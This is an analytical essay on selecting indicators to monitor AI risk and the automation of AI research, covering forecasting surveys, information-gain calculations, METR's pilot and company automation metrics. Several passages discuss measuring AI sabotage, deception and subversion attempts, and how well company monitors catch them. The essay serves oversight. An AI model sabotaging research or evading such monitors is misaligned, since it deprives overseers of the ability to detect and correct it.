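One forecaster's estimate can easily change the order, as it did for the question about AI shutting people out of voting, travel or money. The question's average score was 3.55%, but one superforecaster's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. That superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If they had said 1% instead of 10%, their score would have been about 0.9% and the question would have ranked much lower. Hardly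 anyone has a firm basis for choosing between 1% and 10% here. Two months earlier, in the quick round, the same person's score for this question was 1.8%.

Including such a person in the average is not necessarily wrong. McCaslin and colleagues argue that in a group of eight, an apparent outlier may represent a real faction in a larger population. But a monitoring body would want to know that it was choosing an indicator based on one person's opinion.

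The quick round causes a separate problem because it helped decide which of the 75 questions were studied carefully. The correlation between people's quick scores and later scores was 0.03 for the 2030 questions, which is almost zero. Every superforecaster whose quick answers survive scored the revenue question zero, and it reached the shortlist only because the experts' stand-ins liked it. The question about a million deaths failed the first cut but ranked first in a later survey after the researchers brought it back. The stand-ins were no better at predicting the experts' scores. One of the two randomly chosen questions, about AI systems that buy goods on their own, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the discarded questions may well be better than the ones in the table.

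Respondents found the questions hard to answer. They often began with probabilities that could not all be true, such as a 20% chance of the sign, a 30% chance of extinction given the sign, and a 5% chance of extinction overall. The first two figures alone imply at least a 6% chance of extinction. Respondents were asked to revise such answers, but the accuracy of the revised answers could not be checked within the survey. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately over such long periods or under such conditions.

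Forecasters' good short-term records are only limited evidence that their judgment is reliable here. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere described a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. The first would take 50 years on average to arrive, and until then the people who said 2% would have a worse record than those who said nearly zero. Sempere also wrote that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the forecasters the Institute had chosen for an earlier project. Eight other people with equally good records might therefore have produced a different list.

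### Several signs at once

Scoring questions one at a time does not show which ones overlap, as B and C did in the worked budget. McCaslin and colleagues began to address this by taking four high-scoring questions and asking the superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and the probability of extinction given each. Seven replied. The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and 0.3 times if none did.

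A body needs this kind of information to choose a set of indicators. But four questions require 16 scenarios and ten require 1,024, so nobody could fill in the form for a realistic shortlist. The researchers did not ask the experts to fill it in even for four questions. A body could instead ask about each pair of questions, which would mean 45 pairs for ten questions, but it would miss some three-way overlaps.

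### Questions that would settle a disagreement

Officials may have a different reason to look for good questions. If half of a government's advisers think AI is very dangerous and the other half do not, the government might want to track questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer to agreement. McCaslin and colleagues call a question's usefulness for this purpose its "value of discrimination."

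Value of discrimination is the current distance between two people's forecasts minus the distance they expect once they know the answer. The distance is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, taken in both directions because nobody knows who is right. The value is negative when an answer would be likely to push the two forecasts further apart.

An invented example may help. A worried adviser gives the target a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 2%. They consider a warning sign:

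| | Chance of the sign | Target if it occurs | Target if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried adviser | 50% | 36% | 4% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 11% | 1% |

Adding the divergences in both directions gives a current distance of 0.651 bits. If the sign occurs, the distance is 0.547 bits, only slightly less. If it does not, the distance is 0.061 bits. The advisers also disagree about how likely the sign is, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9 give 1 to 3, or a 25% probability. The expected distance is then 0.25 × 0.547 + 0.75 × 0.061 = 0.183 bits. The value of discrimination is the expected reduction in distance, 0.651 − 0.183 = 0.468 bits, or 72% of the original disagreement.

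Almost all of the agreement in this example arises when the sign does not appear, because the worried adviser then becomes much less worried. A body that wants to settle an argument should therefore ask the worried side what it expects to see soon, and record the answer in advance.

This way of thinking suits the Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which sceptical forecasters and worried experts worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the less worried participants again preferred questions about concrete harms, while the more worried ones preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. All eight superforecasters took part in both projects and the groups of experts overlapped, so the agreement between the projects is weaker evidence than it would be if the participants had been different.

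The projects did differ on whether serious harm from AI would raise or lower estimates of extinction risk. In the conditional trees survey, the experts would raise their estimate by a factor of 1.9 if AI shut large numbers of people out of voting, travel or similar activities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a shock might frighten governments into acting and make the world safer. The Institute replied that the worried group in the adversarial collaboration did reason this way. That group said it would lower its estimate after a series of escalating incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage.

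The Institute explains this by noting that very few experts answered, and that they may expect a weaker reaction to lost rights than to deaths. The question's wording may also matter. The expert who proposed the idea had specified an inadequate response, but the question left out that condition, so respondents had to guess how society would react. If informed people can't agree whether an indicator is good or bad news, a monitoring body should settle that before spending resources on tracking it.

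### Information without a decision

Neither information gain nor value of discrimination depends on what anyone will do with the answer. The three indicators from the worked budget show what difference this makes:

| Purchase | Cost | Information gain | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.253 bits | 4.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.209 bits | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0.205 bits | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.342 bits | 4.36 |

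C is almost exactly as informative as B, because its alarm raises the probability of fast automation from 20% to 86%, but on its own it changes no decision. With a budget of 3, the choice of set also depends on the measure, since A has the higher decision value but B and C together are far more informative.

Information gain has the practical advantage of requiring no estimate of losses, so a monitoring body could reasonably use it to draw up a first list of indicators. The body would still have to check whether any of them could change what somebody does.

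Sempere thought that AI forecasting as a whole had neglected this check. He argued that forecasting is most valuable when someone commissions it for a particular decision. A person considering founding a company, for example, can look up how often new companies succeed and compare the likely income with a salary. The first questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress were about the number of papers on language processing, the share of software in US economic output and the price of graphics chips. Sempere could not see what decision the answers would affect. He suggested asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants, though he admitted that these might make worse forecasting questions.

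McCaslin and colleagues are aware of the problem and answer that the target question should bear strongly on present policy. Events leading up to the target must then matter for policy too, in proportion to how likely they are and how closely they are tied to it. The researchers also describe question-writing as the first stage of a longer cycle, in which forecasters later estimate how much various policies would reduce the risk and policymakers say whether the results were useful.

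The second half of this answer is more convincing than the first. Indicator C is closely tied to a target that matters a great deal for policy, but it has no decision value on its own. The study doesn't specify a decision, so nobody can calculate the decision value of its questions, however good the forecasts are.

The scores also leave out the cost of tracking each question. McCaslin and colleagues count the labour of producing the list as a main drawback of the method, and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. But answering the questions would also cost money, in widely varying amounts. The revenue question requires only published market research, while the pathogen question requires a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists, and one version of the purchasing question requires a representative survey of chief executives at large American companies. Dividing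 the scores by these costs could easily change the order.

### The 2030 questions in 2026

A question stops being useful as an indicator once its answer is known, so an organization using this list today would have to check which questions are still open.

The revenue question requires revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, to double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. Revenue would have to rise at least eightfold by 2029. The question cannot have been answered "yes" by 2026, because several of the periods have yet to finish, but a "no" could come early, since one period without a doubling is enough. However, the question accepts an estimate from any one of four named market research firms, so the highest growth estimate decides the answer. Each period that ends in a doubling makes a final "yes" more likely than the 33% that the superforecasters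 gave it. If the answer comes to look almost certain, monitoring the question will provide little new information.

Other questions could be settled with much less notice. One asks whether an AI system will behave deceptively by 2030. It could resolve "yes" in several ways, the easiest being for a leading AI company to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems engaged in deceptive behaviour. A paragraph in a routine safety report would be enough, even if the behaviour harmed nobody. The question about AI systems that buy things on their own could resolve "yes" about as easily, if products designed to make complex purchasing decisions reach a million users. The question about shutting down a power-seeking system runs until 2050 but could resolve in any year. It counts hacking as power-seeking and covers any system that cost at least $5 million to develop, well below the study's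 cited estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a system that played the board game Go, in 2017.

The forecasts, like the questions, are now dated. The superforecasters gave most of their probabilities in July 2023. Seven of them filled in the form with the 16 scenarios in 2024, and two of the seven had by then roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%.

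## Which test results would change forecasts: the METR pilot study

The forecasters in *Conditional Trees* looked as far ahead as 2100. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR chose a much nearer target question, whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. Most of the study's warning signs were results that AI systems might achieve on research tasks, which a monitoring body could pay to measure.

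METR ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute and surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine-learning research. METR describes the results as suggestive and warns that some of the averages are fragile, because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

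### What counts as three times as fast

The study measures progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The increase from an old model to a new one is the factor by which a team would have to multiply the old model's compute to match the new model. This assumes the team has only the old model's algorithms and about three months to adapt them. If the new model used twice the compute and its algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance, the increase is fourfold.

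Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it grew tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year, so progress that used to take a year would take four months.

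Someone still has to judge when two models perform equally well. The study uses a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value, so nobody can look up the answer. METR also saw signs in participants' written explanations that they understood the terms differently.

Some evidence on acceleration is now available, but only from one company. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a later METR estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The estimate doesn't settle the pilot's question, because a company's own index differs from effective compute and 1.9 is well below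 3.

### Month-long projects and day-long tasks

Without any conditions, the median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%.

METR concludes that this result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but nearly all of that change comes from one group. The month-long result would hardly change a typical expert's forecast. Experts may already have expected it, or they may think it has little to do with acceleration, and the medians don't show which. A median can also hide people who moved in opposite directions.

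The superforecasters' median forecasts were 8% overall and 18% given the month-long result. Someone who held both forecasts could give that result at most a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%. The result would therefore have been at least somewhat surprising to that person.

The other test was RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each takes about a day. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. Participants considered a score of 1.4, which one described as roughly the average of the best human results. Both groups thought they would learn little about acceleration from an AI system reaching that score, since many of them expected AI systems to reach the top of the benchmark by 2027. One participant added that companies would train for the test,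 even if unintentionally. Another doubted that it measured novelty or open-ended planning.

METR takes the contrast as partial support for using longer tasks to predict whether AI can automate research. But the month-long projects were more open-ended than RE-Bench, so length may not explain the contrast. The projects were also hypothetical, and METR lists longer evaluations of this kind as future work.

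A stronger condition changed the experts' forecasts more. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. However, the panel might agree too late to provide a useful warning.

None of these results would settle how acceleration would affect society. In the study, superforecasters and experts estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained.

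### Why an expected result carries little information

The RE-Bench finding follows from a general limit. Information gain is symmetrical: on average, a test result removes as much uncertainty about the target as knowing the target would remove about the result. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the result itself. With U for the target and R for the result:

information gain = H(R) − expected H(R | U) ≤ H(R)

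A result with a 50% chance of occurring could therefore provide up to 1 bit of information about the target. If the chance is 98%, the limit is 0.14 bits, however closely the test resembles real research.

The limit matters when a body decides what score or task length should count as a signal. In the invented example below, fast automation of AI research again has a 20% chance. The body can ask whether AI will match researchers on projects of four lengths by a fixed date.

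| Project length | Chance of success if automation is fast | Chance if it is not | Overall chance | Most it could provide | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.007 bits |
| A week | 95% | 60% | 67% | 0.91 bits | 0.081 bits |
| A month | 80% | 15% | 28% | 0.86 bits | 0.223 bits |
| A year | 6% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.12 bits | 0.017 bits |

The day-long threshold is too easy and the year-long one too hard. The most information a week-long threshold could provide is slightly more than for a month-long one, but the month-long threshold actually provides nearly three times as much because meeting it depends more on whether automation is fast. A body should therefore avoid thresholds that are almost certain to be met or missed, and choose the one that best distinguishes between the futures it cares about. With the losses from the worked budget, the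 month-long threshold also has the highest decision value, at 3.2, compared with 2.3 for the week, 0.2 for the day and zero for the year.

An easy threshold may still be worth watching if doing so takes almost no resources. In the example, failure on day-long projects would rule out fast automation, but the chance of seeing that failure is only 2%.

The body can also record more than a pass or a fail. A yes-or-no result provides at most 1 bit of information, while a score with four equally likely bands could provide up to 2 bits. Participants who were sure that AI would master RE-Bench by 2027 may still have been unsure when it would happen, so the date might have been more informative than whether it happened by 2027.

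### How well forecasters predict the indicators

To set a threshold this way, a body needs to know how likely each result is. *Conditional Trees* could not check its forecasters' estimates, but shorter-term forecasts about AI now have a track record.

The largest regular source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

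The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out under the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, whereas the median expert's forecast amounted to about two. When the panel made its forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would make the miss much larger.

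In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That reading exceeded the public's forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the rise experts expected by December.

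Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose scores were added to the survey some weeks after it opened.

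| Indicator | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
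| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their revenue forecast was off by almost half. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

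Because of the limit described above, poorly predicted indicators such as revenue can be more informative than a benchmark score that most people expected. But being hard to predict doesn't by itself make an indicator informative. The forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology, which may have no bearing on how fast research is being automated.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected them later, but after a year of results the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much, and benchmark results can't settle that dispute.

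Forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that later occurred on four measures of AI progress, and subject experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Todd attributes his own low forecasts partly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last. A METR researcher who made predictions for 2026 in mid-January found them "much too conservative" a month later, Planned Obsolescence reports. The best-known exception is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%.

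If a panel tends to underestimate progress, a threshold it considers an even bet may have a 90% chance of being met. The result could then provide at most 0.47 bits of information instead of 1. A monitoring body could correct for this by setting thresholds somewhat above the panel's even bet, or it could at least compare the panel's forecasts with a simple trend line. Across all the subjects in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat trend extrapolation. But many of those questions concerned rare events or slow-moving trends, so this isn't strong evidence that a trend line would beat a panel on AI.

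### Do people know what would change their minds?

The pilot relies on people knowing how they would react to test scores. Someone can know this even if they are bad at predicting the scores, but it is much harder to check than their predictions.

The nearest thing to a check comes from biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Before the results came out, the forecasters also estimated the risk of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028 and how different trial results would change their estimates.

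Three months later, 65 of them answered again, after learning the results. Although AI had helped far less than most had expected, 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fall was to be expected, since forecasters had associated more successful novices with higher risk. But Parry and colleagues compare groups, not each person's stated and actual reactions, so the study can't show whether the 30 had said in advance that they wouldn't change their estimates.

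They may have had good reason not to. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of the trial, states that the trial had too little statistical power, perhaps because the tasks were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. There were too few successes in either group to detect a modest benefit from AI. RE-Bench had the opposite problem because participants expected AI to do very well on it.

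In a laboratory experiment, Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found that people treat evidence as less informative when they only imagine receiving it. If this applies to forecasters, surveys like METR's will tend to understate how much real results would change their forecasts. The experts who hardly reacted to the imagined month-long projects might react more strongly to real ones. The ranking of the indicators could change too, because Aina and colleagues also found that people have more trouble with some kinds of signal than with others, so the understatement may be larger for some indicators.

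LEAP measured actual changes in forecasts but did not ask participants in advance what would cause them. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI progress exceeded many forecasts over those nine months, yet 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. They may have considered the test results weak evidence about society, as some of METR's participants did, or they may have been slow to react.

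*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the same doubt about larger surveys of AI researchers, whose median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys. The researchers could have been responding to progress, or following the old habit of placing such machines 15 to 25 years away. Questioning the same panel repeatedly may help to distinguish these explanations. LEAP could ask its members now how a particular test result would change their forecasts, then ask for their forecasts again after the result. No published study seems to have compared each person's predicted and actual changes in this way for an indicator of AI progress.

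## Measuring AI research automation: priorities by feasibility and access

The month-long research projects in METR's pilot were hypothetical. Even if an AI system completed a real one, that would only show what AI systems can do, and a company might still leave most of its research to people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, so outsiders need direct evidence from inside the companies.

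Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that could provide such evidence. They argue for tracking the automation of AI research because it could speed up AI progress and widen the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents that write more code than people can read increase the need for oversight, and a company that employs fewer researchers has fewer people to provide it.

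### Fourteen metrics of four kinds

Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from watching research as it happens, and organisational metrics from a company's records of its people, computers, money and rules. The last two columns of the table give Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible and how sensitive each metric is, where sensitivity means how much a company might mind revealing it.

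| No. | Kind | What it measures | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experimental | AI performance on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| 2 | Experimental | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Experimental | Share of staged sabotage that a company's monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Experimental | AI's tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | High | Low to moderate |
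| 5 | Experimental | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Survey | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | High | Low |
| 7 | Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run | Low to moderate | High |
| 8 | Operational | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Operational | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
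| 10 | Operational | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12 | Organisational | How compute is divided between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| 13 | Organisational | Compute's share of research spending (capital share) | High | Moderate |
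| 14 | Organisational | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because no single metric tracks automation perfectly and one can make up for another's weakness. In their example, a rise in both AI's role in high-stakes decisions (7) and defects (9) would be more worrying than a rise in either alone.

Staged and real sabotage (3 and 10) are also more useful when measured together. To measure staged sabotage, a company tells an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment and counts how often the monitoring catches it. This catch rate helps estimate the total number of real attempts, which is hard to judge from the detected ones alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that the same monitoring finds five real attempts in a year. If it catches half of the staged attempts, there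 were perhaps ten real ones, but if it catches one in twenty, there were perhaps a hundred. The estimate is rough, since real sabotage may be harder to catch than staged sabotage.

The links to decisions are looser. Companies need to know whether human review is keeping up with what AI produces, and time spent on review (8) and defects (9) are natural evidence of that. They also need to know whether to put more money into safety research, and could compare how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams (1 and 6). Governments have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. AI's role in decisions (7) and its permissions (14) would inform those choices. But like McCaslin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues don't say which reading should lead to which action, so nobody can calculate a decision value for any of the 14 metrics.

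### Who should collect what

Chan and colleagues sort the measurements for companies by purpose. A company can start with research tests and staff surveys (1 and 6) to see whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other research. Controlled comparisons with people (2) take far more effort. To see how automation affects oversight, the company can start with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists (7, 8 and 14), then add subversion attempts (10) and finally defects (9). It can use headcount, compute and capital share (11, 12 and 13) to see how far automation has gone, and it already has most of that data on file.

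Chan and colleagues consider four indicators the most promising for confidential reports to governments: high-stakes decisions (7), subversion attempts (10), the division of compute (12) and capital share (13). Outsiders can estimate compute use (12) from published spending, and headcount (11) from sources such as LinkedIn. They can also write the time-tracking software and survey questions that companies would need.

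This ranking is based on neglect and effort. Chan and colleagues say they favour metrics that others have relatively neglected. This presumably explains why they don't recommend misalignment tests (4), which are highly feasible but already run by many companies. Neglect is a reasonable clue to a metric's value, because a first measurement usually provides more new information than a tenth, but people also neglect things that aren't worth measuring.

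The effort ratings are also rough. Chan and colleagues list AI's part in high-stakes decisions among the most feasible starting points for companies, but rate its feasibility as low to moderate elsewhere in the same paper. The ratings also don't explain why the government list includes subversion attempts but not permission lists, which are equally sensitive and easier to collect. Chan and colleagues probably consider subversion attempts more important. That is defensible, but a monitoring body that adopts the list should know that it reflects their judgement as well as the ratings. "Effort" here mostly means effort by the company, and the monitoring body would still have to check what it receives.

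### What moves capital share

Capital share has the best combination of ratings on the government list, and it looks like the simplest number of all:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research costs × 100

Chan and colleagues think that standard tax definitions of research could help make the figures comparable between companies. The trouble lies in the interpretation. In this invented example, a company spends 1,000 on research and then one of four things happens:

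| What happens | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 300 | 100 | 60% |
| AI agents take over a third of the staff's work | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% |
| The company runs a larger training run with the same staff | 933 | 300 | 100 | 70% |
| Compute prices rise by 56% and nothing else changes | 933 | 300 | 100 | 70% |
| AI agents take over a third of the work, but compute prices fall by 36% | 450 | 200 | 100 | 60% |

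Automation, a bigger training run and a chip shortage all produce the same reading, and in the last row automation produces no change. The division of compute (12) would help distinguish these cases. If AI agents are doing more research, more compute should go to internal inference (running models for the company's own staff), whereas a bigger training run would put more compute into training. A monitoring body could remove the effect of prices by asking for quantities of compute as well as costs.

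Even then, the capital share could fall while automation advances. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because a researcher with good AI tools gets more done. Companies might then hire more researchers and pay them more.

### What moves researchers' time

Researcher time allocation measures the work more directly. Software, probably using an AI system, would monitor researchers' screens and sort their hours into ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, and interacting with AI, such as instructing an agent or checking its output. The company would report the mean and median share of hours spent on each activity over time. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from ordinary research to interacting with AI as strong evidence of automation.

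Software that monitors researchers' screens would miss time spent thinking away from their desks, and an hour of checking an agent's work may take more mental effort than an hour of coding. A new company priority could also change how people spend their time without any change in automation. Averages are hard to compare between junior and senior teams. Researchers may also object to being monitored, so a company has to resolve privacy concerns before collecting any data.

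Time spent on review is especially easy to misread, because it serves as evidence of both automation and oversight. Suppose it falls from ten hours a week to five. The AI's work may have improved enough to need less checking, other AI systems may be doing the checking, or people may have stopped checking work that still needs it. A government worried about the oversight gap would need to know which. The defect records (9) would help, since more defects should reach production if people have stopped checking, but Chan and colleagues expect that metric to require the most effort.

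### Why new data may not settle the argument

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the same subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of its participants, who came from companies, government, academia and civil society. They found the existing evidence insufficient. Tasks that have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people are hard to score, so benchmarks leave out most of these "messy" tasks. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Companies shared internal information voluntarily, and it was patchy.

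The participants generated and ranked a long list of indicators, from which Toner and colleagues published 14. They marked those that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed especially feasible to collect now:

| | Marked as feasible now | Not marked as feasible now |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as valuable | Length of tasks AI can complete; pace of progress in AI research; researchers' impressions | Messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks that companies delegate to AI |
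| Not marked as valuable | Tests of engineering; tests of running experiments; gap between internal and public models | Tests of ideas; tests of strategy; division of research spending; employment patterns; which tasks AI research involves |

The division of research spending, which includes capital share, has neither mark, although Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible and want governments to collect it. The two groups overlapped, since Toner took part in a preliminary workshop and survey for Chan and colleagues' paper. A body that used only one of the lists would miss the disagreement.

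The participants also doubted that new data would bring the main camps together. Some expected automation to lead quickly to AI far beyond human ability, and others expected progress to level off while people were still better at important things. Each camp can explain away evidence against its view. People who expect fast progress can blame an AI system's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard on the software around the model, and say that software will soon improve. If AI systems take over more tasks, people who expect slow progress can reply that those were the ones that are easy to describe and check.

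Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how the same reading can fit both stories. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of the work is automated, the whole can go at most twice as fast, however fast the machines are. The limit rises to 20-fold with 95% automated and 100-fold with 99%. Both camps can accept a measurement of 95% but disagree about whether the last 5% will resist automation. The step from 95% to 99% would look small on a chart. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the metrics.

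Some readings would still favour one account over another. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do yet, so people remain central even if progress is rapid. A monitoring body could check this by recording which tasks AI research involves each year. This indicator has neither mark in the table, but it has some diagnosticity, meaning that rival accounts predict different readings of it. The speed at which AI advances from engineering to experiments to ideas may also help, though Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on the most advanced stages until shortly before full automation.

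### What the companies publish

Anthropic has since published the most detailed figures on how much research is delegated to AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no human takes part. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model, Claude, led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

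Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude then examined how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

Using Claude to rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. A judge with a constant bias would distort the measured share at any one time more than the trend, but a company that replaces the judge with each new model could distort the trend too. The results also depend on the cut-off between levels. Over 90% of the work is at level 3 or above and only 26% is at level 4, so nearly two-thirds is at level 3. A modest improvement in Claude, or slightly more lenient scoring, could move much of that work to level 4. The rise from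 under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude does 26 times as much research.

Along with the index, Anthropic published two further measurements that roughly match Chan and colleagues' metrics on subversion attempts and the division of compute. In August, automatic monitoring blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. A blocked action may not be an attempt at subversion, since the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's other monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The company cautions that this share is an imperfect measure of effort because safety research often needs less compute.

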